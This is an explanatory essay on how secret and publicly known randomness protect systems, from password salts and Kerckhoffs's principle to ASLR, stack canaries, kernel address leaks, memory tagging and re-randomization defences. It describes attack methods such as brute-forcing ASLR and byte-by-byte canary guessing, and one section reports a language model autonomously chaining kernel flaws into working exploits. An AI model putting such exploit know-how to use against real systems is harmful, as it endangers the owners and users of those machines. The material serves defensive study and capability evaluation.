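# Secret randomness and public-distribution randomness as sources of security guarantees

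## What a random value protects, and when the attacker may learn it

Computer systems generate random values for protection, such as encryption keys, login codes, and the positions at which a program places its data in memory. Some of these values protect only as long as an attacker does not know them, while others work even when they are public. An ordinary password login uses one of each.

The password is the secret, since anyone who knows it can log in. The salt is a random string that the website generates for each account and combines with the password. The website then runs the combination through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string of fixed length and is impractical to reverse. It stores the resulting hash, then repeats the calculation at each login and compares the new hash with the stored one. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*,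 the US standards institute's login rules, requires a salt of at least 32 bits, stored along with the hash. A thief who steals the password file therefore usually gets the salts too.

Letting a thief read the salts in a stolen password file does little harm. Suppose the file has a million accounts and the thief has a list of ten million likely passwords. Without salts, the thief hashes the list once, which takes ten million calculations, and looks up every account in the result. With a different salt on each account, the thief has to hash the list again for every account, which takes ten trillion calculations even when the salts are known. A salt adds no work for a thief who targets a single account, which still takes at most ten million calculations. Timing also matters a little, because someone who could predict the salts could compute the hashes before the break-in.

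NIST also recommends hashing again with a secret key, which the website stores apart from the password file. The key makes guessing passwords from a stolen file impractical "as long as the secret key value remains secret". If the key leaks too, the thief can test guesses as if the passwords had only been salted and hashed.

### The attacker knows the method

Cryptographers have long expected to keep only a system's key secret. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. He reasoned that an army has to give this equipment to many people and could lose a copy in any battle, so a cipher that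 depends on keeping it secret is fit only for commanders in chief.

Shannon gave the idea its mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. The enemy knows the family and the probabilities, and lacks only the key that was chosen. In the terms used from here on, the enemy knows the *distribution*, the rule by which random values are drawn, but not the *drawn value*.

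Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows which type of cipher is in use. Real codebreakers often do not, but Shannon answered that they can treat the type as one more part of the key. If three types are equally plausible, hiding the choice adds about 1.6 bits to what the codebreaker must guess, which is hardly enough to rely on. He called his assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also thought it realistic in the long run, because one has to expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

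The modern reading of the second and third requirements is a little broader. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, takes them together to mean that any secret is a point where a system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied the rule to machine learning and added the condition that an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract the secret from its answers. Fresh randomness for each input meets this condition, provided the distribution is public. A single random vector added to every output of a neural network fails it, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

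### Two guarantees

Suppose a defence draws a value from a distribution D. Its designers can offer two sorts of promise.

Under a *secret-value guarantee*, an attacker who knows D and the whole procedure but not the drawn value s wins with probability at most ε. The bound usually covers only attackers with limited computing power, and it no longer holds once the attacker learns s.

A *public-distribution guarantee* has a different form:

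for every attack a, chosen with full knowledge of D and the procedure, Pr[a succeeds against r] ≤ δ, where r is a fresh draw from D.

The attacker can study D for as long as they like, but they must choose a before r is drawn.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives a simple example from data processing. A program has to estimate the squared length of a long list of numbers (the sum of their squares) without storing the list. It draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each position, keeps only the signed total, and reports the square of that total. For the list (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared length is 4. Of the sixteen possible sign patterns, two give a total of plus or minus 4, eight give plus or minus 2, and six give 0. The average of the squares is (2 × 16 + 8 × 4)/16 = 4, which is correct, and the average is also correct for any other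 list chosen before the program draws the signs.

If someone sees the signs (+, −, +, +) before choosing the list, they can choose (1, −1, 1, 1), which still has squared length 4, but the program returns 16. With a million positions, the same method gives an estimate a million times too large. The distribution of the signs was public in both cases, so the error comes entirely from choosing the list after seeing the signs.

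The two guarantees overlap, because a secret key also has a public distribution. For every guess a at an n-bit key, even one chosen with full knowledge of D, the probability that the key equals a is 2^−n. This is a public-distribution guarantee with δ = 2^−n, but it covers only the first guess. If that guess fails and the key stays the same, the attacker knows at least that the key isn't a. If a fresh value were drawn instead, the second guess would succeed with the same probability as the first.

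### When, for how long, and at what cost

It is therefore more useful to ask when the attacker may learn the drawn value. The attacker must never learn a password or the secret offset that an operating system adds to a program's memory addresses. In other cases the attacker may learn the value only after acting, as when an examiner draws a random challenge for someone who has already committed to an answer. Sometimes the attacker may know the value at any time, because the guarantee concerns an average over the whole distribution, and learning one value doesn't change that average. The noise that some image classifiers add to their inputs is an example. In practice, though, a computer estimates the average from a limited number of draws, and an attacker who knows those draws beforehand may be able to tailor an attack to the estimate, as with the four signs.

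There is a demanding version of "only after acting" in work on algorithms that process a stream of data with little memory. Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, let the attacker observe the algorithm's entire internal state at every step. *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024) spells out the order of a round. The attacker submits the next item, the algorithm draws fresh random bits and updates its memory, and then the attacker sees the bits, the memory and the answer. No secret key exists anywhere in this game. Ajtai and colleagues call it surprising that any such algorithms exist, and the price can be high: merely approximating the rank of a matrix to within a certain constant factor takes memory that grows in proportion to n, the size of the problem. ("White-box" is a slippery term. In this work the attacker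 sees every value already drawn, whereas Carlini and colleagues let a defender facing a white-box attacker keep a small secret.)

Revealing a random value after it is used is safe only if the attacker has finished acting. Suppose a program keeps each incoming number with some fixed probability, flipping a fresh coin each time, and the attacker can see whether it kept the last one. The attacker first sends 0.5. If the program keeps it, the attacker next sends the number halfway up to 1, otherwise the number halfway down to 0, and goes on halving the remaining range in the same way. Every number the program keeps is then smaller than every number it drops. As Woodruff and Zhou point out, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is useless as an estimate of the stream's median. The attacker saw each coin flip only after it was used, but the guarantee was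 about the whole sample, which was still being filled.

A *leak* is any way an attacker learns part or all of a drawn value, even indirectly through the system's own answers. For example, an attacker who sees only the estimates from the program with the random signs can add one position at a time, keeping it if the estimate jumps and dropping it otherwise. The estimate then grows at least as fast as n^1.5, although the true squared length never exceeds n.

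The longer a random value stays in use, the more damage a leak can do. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a military cipher need only hold for three or four hours, since orders go stale, and that an army could always change its key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every later message in the same key. He agreed that a system must allow for changing keys, but called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. A key used for many messages is a *lasting secret*, a drawn value whose leak undoes the security of all its later uses. *Fresh randomness*, a new value for each use, limits the damage by design. Many systems combine the two by keeping an encryption key, sometimes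 for years, and drawing new random coins for each message they encrypt.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

*Entropy* measures how hard a value is for an attacker to guess. A value with n bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one of 2^n equally likely values. A long password can still have little entropy because people choose some passwords more often than others, which is why NIST has websites reject common and compromised ones. Entropy also does not measure how much a system leaks about a value when using it. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, about 88 bits, which is too many to try one by one. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English text are enough to determine the solution.

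For blind guessing the sums are simple. Against a fixed n-bit secret, an attacker who never repeats a guess succeeds within k tries with probability k/2^n, up to certainty at k = 2^n. If the defender redraws the value before every try, earlier failures teach the attacker nothing, and the probability is 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^k. With a 4-bit value, one of sixteen, the figures are these:

| Tries | Fixed secret | Redrawn before each try |
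|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 22.8% |
| 8 | 50% | 40.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 64.4% |
| 32 | 100% | 87.3% |

On average, the attacker needs 8.5 guesses to find the fixed value and 16 to find the changing one, so redrawing only roughly doubles the number of guesses. Redrawing helps mainly against leaks, because whatever the attacker learns goes out of date.

NIST's rules for login codes reflect this arithmetic. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and the default limit is 100 consecutive failed attempts, so a guesser has one chance in ten thousand. When a website sends codes to a user's device, issuing a new code must not reset the count. Otherwise, an attacker could keep requesting codes, make 100 guesses at each, and have an even chance of getting in after about 7,000 codes.

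The same reasoning covers any defence that fails independently with probability p on each try. Over N tries, it fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A defence that stops 99% of attempts fails at least once in 100 tries with probability 63%, and in 500 tries with probability 99.3%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker in the paper resubmits the same input to a randomized image classifier until the classifier errs. If the defender fixes the random seed, the classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help. But the noise then stays the same, and an attacker who learns it can look for an input that the classifier gets wrong under that noise.

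### Short seeds and keyed functions

Computers usually need more random bits than is convenient to draw, so they draw a short random *seed* and stretch it. A *pseudorandom generator* is an algorithm that stretches the seed so that someone who knows the algorithm but not the seed can't, with reasonable effort, tell the output from true randomness. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) uses a toy version with a 3-bit seed and a 4-bit output. Eight seeds can produce at most eight of the sixteen possible outputs, so an attacker can list those and check whether a given string is among them. The generator's outputs always pass this check, while truly random strings pass at most half the time. With a 1,024-bit seed, the list would have 2^1024 entries whether the generator adds one bit or a million, so the effort of this search depends almost entirely on the length of the seed.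 Most computer scientists believe secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it. There would be none if every problem whose solutions are easy to check also had solutions that are easy to find.

A *keyed pseudorandom function* uses a short secret key to turn a public procedure into what looks like an enormous table of random entries, any of which the key holder can compute directly. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to build one, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. No efficient attacker can tell the function they built from a truly random one, even by choosing which entries to see.

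Many working systems provide weaker guarantees. A hash table stores each entry in a slot computed from the entry's hash, and it becomes very slow if too many entries land in the same slot. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript on Node.js web servers, mixed a random seed into the hashes of most strings, but not those that look like whole numbers. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) shows that "1234", "34002" and "525522" all start at slot 1234 in a table of 32,768 slots. A request of about two megabytes, full of such collisions, could hang a powerful laptop for half a minute. The fix scrambles the numbers with secret multipliers that the server picks at random at startup. Cheung does not present the result as cryptographically secure. The protection relies on remote attackers never seeing a hash value and finding response times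 too noisy to measure usefully. If the multipliers leaked, an attacker could again craft requests that stall the server, until it restarted and picked new ones.

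## Random memory layouts and how attackers learn them

Like V8's secret multipliers, the secret in address space layout randomization (ASLR), a much older defence, lasts until the server restarts. When a program starts, the operating system picks a random offset and adds it to the memory addresses of the program's code and data.

ASLR is meant to hinder attacks that corrupt memory. Programs written in C or C++ do not automatically check that data fits into the space reserved for it. If a web server reserves 64 bytes for part of a request and copies in something longer, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That often includes a *return address*, the location the processor will jump to when it finishes the current function, so whoever wrote the request can choose where the processor jumps.

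Early attackers included their own code in the request and made the processor run it. Most systems now treat each stretch of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so code that arrives as data will not run. Attackers responded by using code already in memory. The standard C library, which every Unix program loads, contains a function that runs any command passed to it. To jump to that function, an attacker needs its address. Without ASLR, they can look it up on their own copy of the software. With ASLR, the address differs from one machine to the next, and jumping to a wrong one usually crashes the program.

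### Sixteen bits on a web server

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked PaX, a set of changes to Linux that included an early version of ASLR. The machines they used had 32-bit addresses, and PaX randomized only 16 of those bits for the area with the libraries, giving 65,536 possible offsets. It could not vary the lowest 12 bits because they give a position within a page, the 4,096-byte unit in which the system allocates memory, and pages have to stay aligned. PaX also left the top four bits fixed so that programs could still reserve large unbroken stretches of memory.

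The researchers attacked an Apache web server after adding a flaw modelled on a real one in an Oracle module. Apache hands each connection to a child process, which is a copy of a parent process and has the same memory layout. When a wrong guess crashed a child, the parent made another copy with the same layout, so the attackers could rule out one offset with each guess. They could recognise the right guess because it left the connection hanging for 16 seconds, while a wrong one closed it at once. The search takes 32,768 guesses on average, or 6.4 megabytes of traffic. In ten trials, the attackers took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216, to get a remote shell, which let them run commands on the server.

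Shacham and colleagues concluded that ASLR on 32-bit machines does no more than slightly slow the spread of worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Randomizing the top four bits as well would make the search take sixteen times longer, but at the speed of their test it would still average under an hour.

*Re: Re: On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* (Eren, 2004) quotes at length an objection that Brad, a developer from the Linux-hardening project grsecurity, posted to the security mailing list Dailydave. Brad accused the researchers of setting up "optimum, unrealistic conditions" and then generalizing. They seemed to have attacked over a local network, where connecting is about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and their Apache server accepted 150 connections at once, which other servers don't. Apache also kept a pointer to the attacker's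 text in a convenient place, so they didn't have to guess a second, 24-bit offset.

Network speed and the number of connections only affect how long the attack takes. If every guess had taken a hundred times as long, the attack would have averaged six hours. The convenient pointer is a stronger objection. By Shacham and colleagues' count, traditional attacks of this kind have to search 40 bits if they must guess both offsets together, and 25 bits if they can find them one after the other. Searching even 25 bits would have taken more than a day on the fast network.

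Thousands of crashes in a few minutes are conspicuous, and PaX's developers recommended running a program that watches for them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help. They argued that no administrator can diagnose an attack in 216 seconds, and that if the program shuts the server down automatically, anyone who can crash the server can easily take the site offline. If the program reacts only to ten or more crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and expect to finish in two and a half days.

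Brad thought a sensible watcher would need fewer than five crashes over a long period before taking the service offline. An hour offline could well cost a shop less than the theft of 100,000 card numbers, and PaX can save a copy of the program's memory at each crash, which an administrator can use to find the flaw. Brad has a point, since a limit on failures also protects six-digit login codes. But many servers had no such limit and kept restarting crashed processes for as long as attackers kept crashing them.

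### One byte at a time

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to end this kind of guessing. They assumed at least 40 random bits, which would take 115 years on average to guess at the speed of their test. But in *Hacking Blind* (2014), Bittau, Belay and colleagues counted only 28 random bits on 64-bit Linux and 16 on the 64-bit Mac OS X of the time. Guessing 28 bits would still take 134 million attempts on average, which they considered impractical, so they avoided guessing the whole value at once.

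Attackers had already used the trick against *canaries*, another defence with a secret value. A canary is a random number that the program places just before a return address. An overflow that reaches the return address has to run over the canary first, and the program stops if the canary has changed. On a 64-bit machine the canary has eight bytes, so guessing it whole could take up to 2^64 tries. But an attacker who controls the exact length of the overflow can overwrite just the first byte. If the new byte is wrong, the program crashes. If it happens to equal the old one, nothing has changed and the program carries on. At most 256 tries settle the first byte, another 256 settle the second, and 8 × 256 = 2,048 settle all eight. (Linux always sets one of the bytes to zero, so an attacker there really has seven to find.)

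More generally, if an n-bit secret consists of blocks of b bits and the attacker can test each block separately, the maximum number of tries falls from 2^n to (n/b) × 2^b. The secret has as much entropy as before, but every crash leaks a little of it. Bittau and colleagues applied the same method to the addresses stored next to the canary, which reveal the memory layout. They compared the average number of requests it takes to find one address:

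| System | Random bits | Guessing the whole offset | Byte by byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Linux | 16 | 32,768 | 512 |
| 64-bit Linux | 28 | about 134 million | 640 |
| 64-bit Mac OS X | 16 | 32,768 | 640 |

Guessing the whole offset at once takes 4,096 times as much work on 64-bit Linux as on 32-bit Linux, but guessing it one byte at a time takes only 1.25 times as much, because there is just one more byte to find.

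Bittau and colleagues' automated attack took over three different servers in under 4,000 requests each, without a copy of the program it was attacking. It took over the web server nginx in 2,401 requests, which took about a minute. The attack is easy to notice because nginx logs every crash, but the researchers argued that a fast attacker may finish before anyone looks. Some systems wait 30 seconds before restarting a crashed process. The researchers calculated that this delay would lengthen a streamlined attack of 1,000 requests to about eight hours, which might pass unnoticed overnight on a small site.

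The method works only if the server restarts after a crash with the same secrets. Bittau and colleagues therefore recommended drawing new secrets each time the program restarts, so that a byte the attacker has already found doesn't help in guessing the next canary. Shacham and colleagues had shown, however, that redrawing adds at most one bit of security against guesses at the whole value. Windows already redrew canaries and the location of the program's own code at each restart, because it has no equivalent of Apache's copied processes. But Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X moved their shared system libraries only when the machine rebooted, and people who put their laptops to sleep may not reboot for weeks.

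MySQL, one of the three servers, did choose a new canary after each crash. The attack still worked because MySQL's flaw let an overflow skip the canary and the default settings left the program's own code at a fixed address.

### Leaked addresses and timing

An attacker who can use a flaw to read a single address from a running program does not have to guess. ASLR moves each region of memory as a block, so the distances within a region stay the same. Suppose function A lies 5,000 bytes from the start of a library and function B lies 9,200 bytes from the start. If an attacker learns that A is at address 7,405,000, the library must start at 7,400,000 and B must be at 7,409,200. The attacker can locate every other function in the library the same way, whether the offset had 16 random bits or 40.

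Shuffling the functions inside the library would prevent this inference. Shacham and colleagues estimated that a compiler could add 10 to 12 bits of entropy by doing so. But programs on the same machine share their libraries, so any user could look up the order. Shuffling also does not make it harder to guess the address of a single function, which was all their attack needed.

Attackers learning the memory layout is even more of a problem in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls all other programs. Linux also randomizes the kernel's position in memory, a technique called KASLR. The attacker often already runs a program on the machine, such as a phone app, and wants the kernel's privileges. The program can't read the kernel's addresses directly, but it may be able to infer them by measuring how long operations take.

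One source of timing differences is the TLB, a small cache where the processor keeps the physical locations of recently used addresses. The cache has a limited number of places, so new entries push out old ones, and an address takes longer to use once its entry is gone. An attacker can fill the cache and time later memory accesses to work out which places the kernel's entries occupy, which reveals something about the kernel's addresses.

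In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad*, Maar, Giner and colleagues (2025) analysed 127 kernel defences and found three that make this leak precise enough to locate individual objects in kernel memory. One enforces strict memory permissions, and the other two change how the kernel maps its heap and its stacks, where it keeps working data. Their attacks took between 0.3 and 17.8 seconds on recent Intel processors and were almost never wrong. They argue that the stack defence makes the system less secure.

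Timing can also reveal addresses without the TLB. The KernelSnitch attack times the kernel's searches of its own tables, which take longer when more entries share a slot, as in V8's hash tables. Maar's *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks* develops this into a practical way to locate objects on the kernel's heap. Maar tested it on nine setups, including ThinkPad laptops, a Raspberry Pi 3 and a Pixel 8a phone.

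### A part of memory that never moved

Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) describes an attack on Pixel phones that needed neither a guess nor a leak. The Linux kernel keeps a *linear map*, a range of addresses that covers all of the machine's physical memory in order. The kernel's own data therefore has two addresses, a randomized one and one in the linear map. On 64-bit Arm systems the linear map always starts at the same address, and Pixel phones load the kernel at the same physical location on every boot. As a result, the linear-map address of any piece of kernel data never changes between boots, and the kernel's writable data can be modified through it.

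The linear map starts at a fixed address because Linux allows memory to be added to a running system. Android's kernel has a fairly small range of addresses, and starting the map as low as possible leaves room for added memory, which a phone will almost certainly never have. The kernel could support both added memory and a randomized map, but its developers decided not to put in the effort. When Google Project Zero reported the fixed map and the fixed loading location, the Linux and Pixel teams both replied that this was intended behaviour.

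Many other phones load the kernel at a random physical location, but this solves only part of the problem. Project Zero restarted a Samsung S23 a hundred times, each time running a program that allocated about 5 gigabytes of memory, and found that the program received some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker can therefore place chosen data at a kernel address they can predict. Jenkins (2026), in *[RFC PATCH] arm64* put the accuracy of such predictions at over 90% shortly after a restart and argued for randomizing the linear map again.

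Kernel developers have since tried to make the kernel's fixed address useless to attackers instead of secret. Biesheuvel (2026), in *[PATCH v6 00/15] arm64*, proposed removing the kernel's data from the linear map, so that attackers could no longer use its address there to write to it. This protection would hold even against an attacker who knows the whole layout, but it covers only the kernel's fixed data, not memory the kernel allocates later.

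This change has been slow to arrive. Deacon (2026), in *[GIT PULL] arm64 updates for 7.2*, submitted a version that makes the data read-only in the linear map, but reverted the data's complete removal from the map. Even the read-only version crashed some configurations at startup, because other kernel code still wrote to the data through the linear map. Biesheuvel fixed this by applying the restriction later in startup, and wrote in the change note, in the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/arch/arm64, branch v7.2-rc2* (2026), that the removal would return in improved form for version 7.3.

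### Four-bit tags

Memory tagging adds a much shorter secret. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and stores a matching tag in the unused top bits of any pointer to that memory. If the two tags differ when a program uses the pointer, the processor can stop the program. An attacker who knows the right address may therefore still fail without the right tag.

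Four bits allow only sixteen tags, so an attacker who can keep guessing will soon hit the right one. Tagging is therefore useful mainly where a failed guess crashes the program and somebody notices. But if the system always gives neighbouring blocks of memory different tags, a simple overflow from one block into the next fails even if the attacker knows both tags.

Because a tag has so few possible values, a leak matters a great deal. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, uses a stricter version of Arm's design and tries to block several ways of learning the tags. The processor checks each tag at the moment of access, so an attacker can't do anything between a wrong guess and the crash. The system often reseeds the pseudorandom generator that chooses the tags, which makes them harder to predict. Apple also designed the chip so that tags don't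 affect the work a processor does ahead of time on instructions it may not need, because the timing of that work could reveal the tags.

An attacker may also find a route that tagging does not cover. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics processors that let a malicious Android app run its own code in a Pixel 8's kernel even with kernel tagging switched on. The same researcher had already found another flaw in that driver with the same effect. Arm and Android released fixes in May 2025.

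### When a language model writes the attack

An attacker usually needs two flaws to defeat KASLR, one that reveals an address and another that lets the attacker use it. Finding and combining them used to take an expert a lot of time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's language model could do this without human help after an initial request. In nearly a dozen examples, the model combined two, three or four flaws in the Linux kernel into a working attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In one of them, it used one flaw to get past KASLR, a second to read an important piece of kernel data, and a third to write to memory the kernel had already released. The model also found a place where the kernel deliberately reveals one of its own addresses.

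The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had almost never produced a working exploit by itself. It exploited flaws it had found in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the experiment was repeated. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that they were most concerned in internal testing by Mythos Preview's ability both to turn flaws into usable parts and to combine those parts into complete attacks.

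Mythos Preview did much worse at remote attacks. It found Linux kernel flaws that a remote attacker can trigger, but failed to exploit any of them in several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences, without singling out KASLR.

The model did break into FreeBSD, another operating system, over the internet, through a 17-year-old flaw in its file server. FreeBSD does not randomize its kernel's position, so the attack needed no leak, and the flawed function had no canary. The model still had to find a value that depended on the machine's identity and start time, which could have taken up to 2^32 guesses. But some of these servers send their identity and approximate start time to anyone who requests them, which reduced the number to a handful.

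Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken defences that work only by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through such steps quickly. But they list KASLR, along with the rule that memory is never both writable and executable, as a "hard barrier" that remains important.

Nearly a dozen attacks have got past KASLR, but it is still a hard barrier in the sense that an attacker without a leak can't get through by working harder at the same flaw. An attacker who can easily search for a second flaw will sometimes find one, and for that attacker KASLR mostly adds work. The ban on memory that is both writable and executable doesn't depend on a secret, so a leaked address doesn't disable it.

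The protection ASLR still offers therefore depends on where the attacker is. Project Zero had written three years earlier that KASLR no longer works against attackers who can run programs on the machine, but it says KASLR is still important for stopping remote attackers, who usually can't time the processor or browse the machine's memory and have to make the target send back an address. Even attackers on the machine don't always use the leaks that researchers describe. Project Zero and Google's threat analysts had yet to see anyone use a hardware timing leak to bypass KASLR on Android outside the laboratory.

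Jenkins made a similar observation about real attackers more than nine years after researchers discovered such leaks, and expected that randomizing the linear map again would make exploits "significantly harder to write". That is a good reason to randomize it while people write the exploits. The extra difficulty gives less protection against a model that can write them overnight, unless randomization also makes the exploit depend on a leak that doesn't exist.

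## Changing the random layout again and again

A leaked address is useful to an attacker only until the program's layout changes. A *moving target defence* randomises the layout again while the program is running, so that whatever the attacker has learned goes out of date. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) call the idea promising and appealing, but argue that its benefits are often much smaller than expected. The benefit depends largely on whether the attacker is guessing the layout or using a leak.

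### Why redrawing barely slows a guesser

Suppose a layout has N = 2^n equally likely positions. If it stays fixed, an attacker who never repeats a guess needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 2^(n−1).

If the defender redraws the layout before every try, each try succeeds with probability 1/N, regardless of earlier tries. Let E be the average number of tries needed to succeed. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − 1/N it fails and the attacker starts over. So E = 1 + (1 − 1/N)E, which gives E = N = 2^n.

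The ratio is slightly less than two, so changing the layout repeatedly adds at most one bit of security, as Shacham and colleagues found. With 16 random bits, the average number of tries rises from 32,768 to 65,536, and their attack on Apache would have taken about seven minutes instead of three and a half. Evans and colleagues point out that a factor of two matters little. A short secret can still be guessed quickly, and a long one was already infeasible to guess.

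### The race between leak and use

Redrawing helps more against leaks. Suppose the defender redraws the layout every T seconds, and the attacker needs d seconds to turn a leaked address into an attack. If the leak happens at a random moment, the time left until the next redraw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The address stays valid long enough for the attack if more than d seconds are left. This has probability 1 − d/T, or zero if d is longer than T.

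If the defender redraws the layout every 50 milliseconds and an attack takes 20, each attempt succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can start again with a fresh leak has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, 94% in three and 99% in five. Shortening the period to 20 milliseconds stops the attack, but at 21 milliseconds each attempt still succeeds slightly less than 5% of the time, so an attacker who keeps trying needs only 21 attempts on average.

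The period therefore has to be shorter than the fastest attack, unless something limits the number of attempts. Using an out-of-date address will usually crash the program, so a limit on crashes would help here, as it does against guessing. The formula also assumes that the attacker can't tell when the redraws happen. An attacker who could detect them would leak an address right after a redraw and have nearly the whole 50 milliseconds to use it.

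Evans and colleagues note that attackers can build an exploit from leaked information automatically, so the delay between the leak and the attack may be little more than two trips across the network. Attacks take longer on programs that also shuffle their code internally, because the attacker can no longer work out the rest of the layout from one address. They have to use the flaw to read a page of code, then follow its jumps to other pages and read those, until they have enough short fragments to chain into an attack. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, timed this on programs such as nginx and Firefox. They concluded that the layout must change at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program, to stop the attacker from collecting a useful set of fragments. They warn that this limit does not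 apply to other threats, such as timing leaks.

### Systems that redraw while running

In *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015), Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues doubted that rerandomization should run on a clock. An earlier system could redraw the layout once a second, but they thought one second was enough for a remote attacker to leak an address and use it. Their system, TASR, uses the program's inputs and outputs to decide when to rerandomize. A remote attacker learns something only when the program sends output, and can use it only when the program next reads input. TASR therefore moves the code before any input that follows an output, so the leaked address is out of date when the attack arrives, however fast the attacker is.

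Bigelow and colleagues tested TASR on nginx with a tool that carries out the byte-by-byte attack. Each request triggered a new random layout, so the bytes the tool collected never formed a valid address, and the tool failed in the first of its six stages.

Bigelow and colleagues reported that TASR slowed benchmark programs by 2.1% on average and 10.1% at worst, but these programs mostly compute. Eight of the eleven changed their layout seven times or fewer in a whole run, whereas a web server would change its layout with almost every request. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't capture the resulting slowdown. They also compared TASR with programs compiled in a slower mode that makes debugging easier. *Making Code Re-randomization Practical with MARDU* (Jelesnianski, Yom and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers put the slowdown at 30–50% against normally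 compiled programs.

TASR moves code but leaves data where it is. Moving either one requires updating every stored address that points to it. C programs may store a data address as an ordinary integer, so a system that moved data couldn't always identify which integers to update. An attacker who learns where a data object is can therefore still find it after a redraw. They may even be able to make the program call a function through a pointer whose location has leaked, although they can no longer chain code fragments freely. TASR also doesn't protect a browser from the JavaScript it runs, because a script inside the browser can read a leaked address without waiting for any output.

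*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) does use a timer, but a much faster one that moves a program's code every 20 to 50 milliseconds. Williams-King and colleagues compared it with published page-by-page attacks, which took at least 2.3 seconds, or 46 periods of 50 milliseconds. Even an attack that needs only a single leak has to cross the network, and they note that servers are often tens of milliseconds away from their attackers.

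To redraw this often, Shuffler replaces code addresses in the program's data with positions in a hidden table, so it only has to update the table after a move. A separate thread prepares the next copy of the code in the background, and the program's own threads spend only 0.3% of their time on the switch. The average slowdown is 14.9% with a redraw every 50 milliseconds. But the background thread also needs a processor, and Jelesnianski and colleagues put the slowdown at around 55% when four nginx processes and their four shuffling threads share two processor cores.

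The table positions don't change, so an attacker who learns one can still make the program call the whole function listed there. Shuffler also can't move the loader, the code that brings libraries into memory, and has no way to pause the program if a shuffle takes too long.

Jelesnianski and colleagues regard any fixed period between layout changes as a weakness, since a script running inside a browser may leak an address and use it before the period ends. Their system, MARDU, marks code so that the processor can run it but the program can't read it. It changes the layout only when a process crashes, including crashes caused by trying to read code. Functions move to new addresses, but a small entry point to each one stays in place. The average slowdown is 5.5%.

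MARDU redraws the layout only when something suspicious happens, which saves work but requires it to detect the attack. Evans and colleagues had warned that a sophisticated attacker may be able to probe a system without triggering a redraw, and suggested redrawing on a timer as well as in response to events. Timing leaks from the processor are one way to probe undetected, and MARDU's threat model excludes them.

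Some designs save time by moving less of the program. Li, Bao and Chung (2024), in *Randomize the Running Function When It Is Disclosed*, argue that a single probe reveals only a little code, so there is no need to move all the code. *Dynamic and Secure Memory Transformation in Userspace* describes Chameleon, which rearranges only the stack, every 50 milliseconds, and slows programs by 1.1%. The Morpheus processor has hardware support for re-randomizing at run time, but *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes encrypting pointers instead, argues that the extra security requires a good deal of additional hardware and bookkeeping.

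### Which attacks redrawing can stop

Evans and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker needs to know. Redrawing doesn't help if the attack doesn't depend on the secret. For example, an attacker who tricks a website into running database commands of the attacker's choosing doesn't need to know where the web server's code is. Redrawing also doesn't help if the attacker can get the program to apply the secret for them. Someone who reuses one of Shuffler's table positions does much the same thing, since the program looks up the current address itself.

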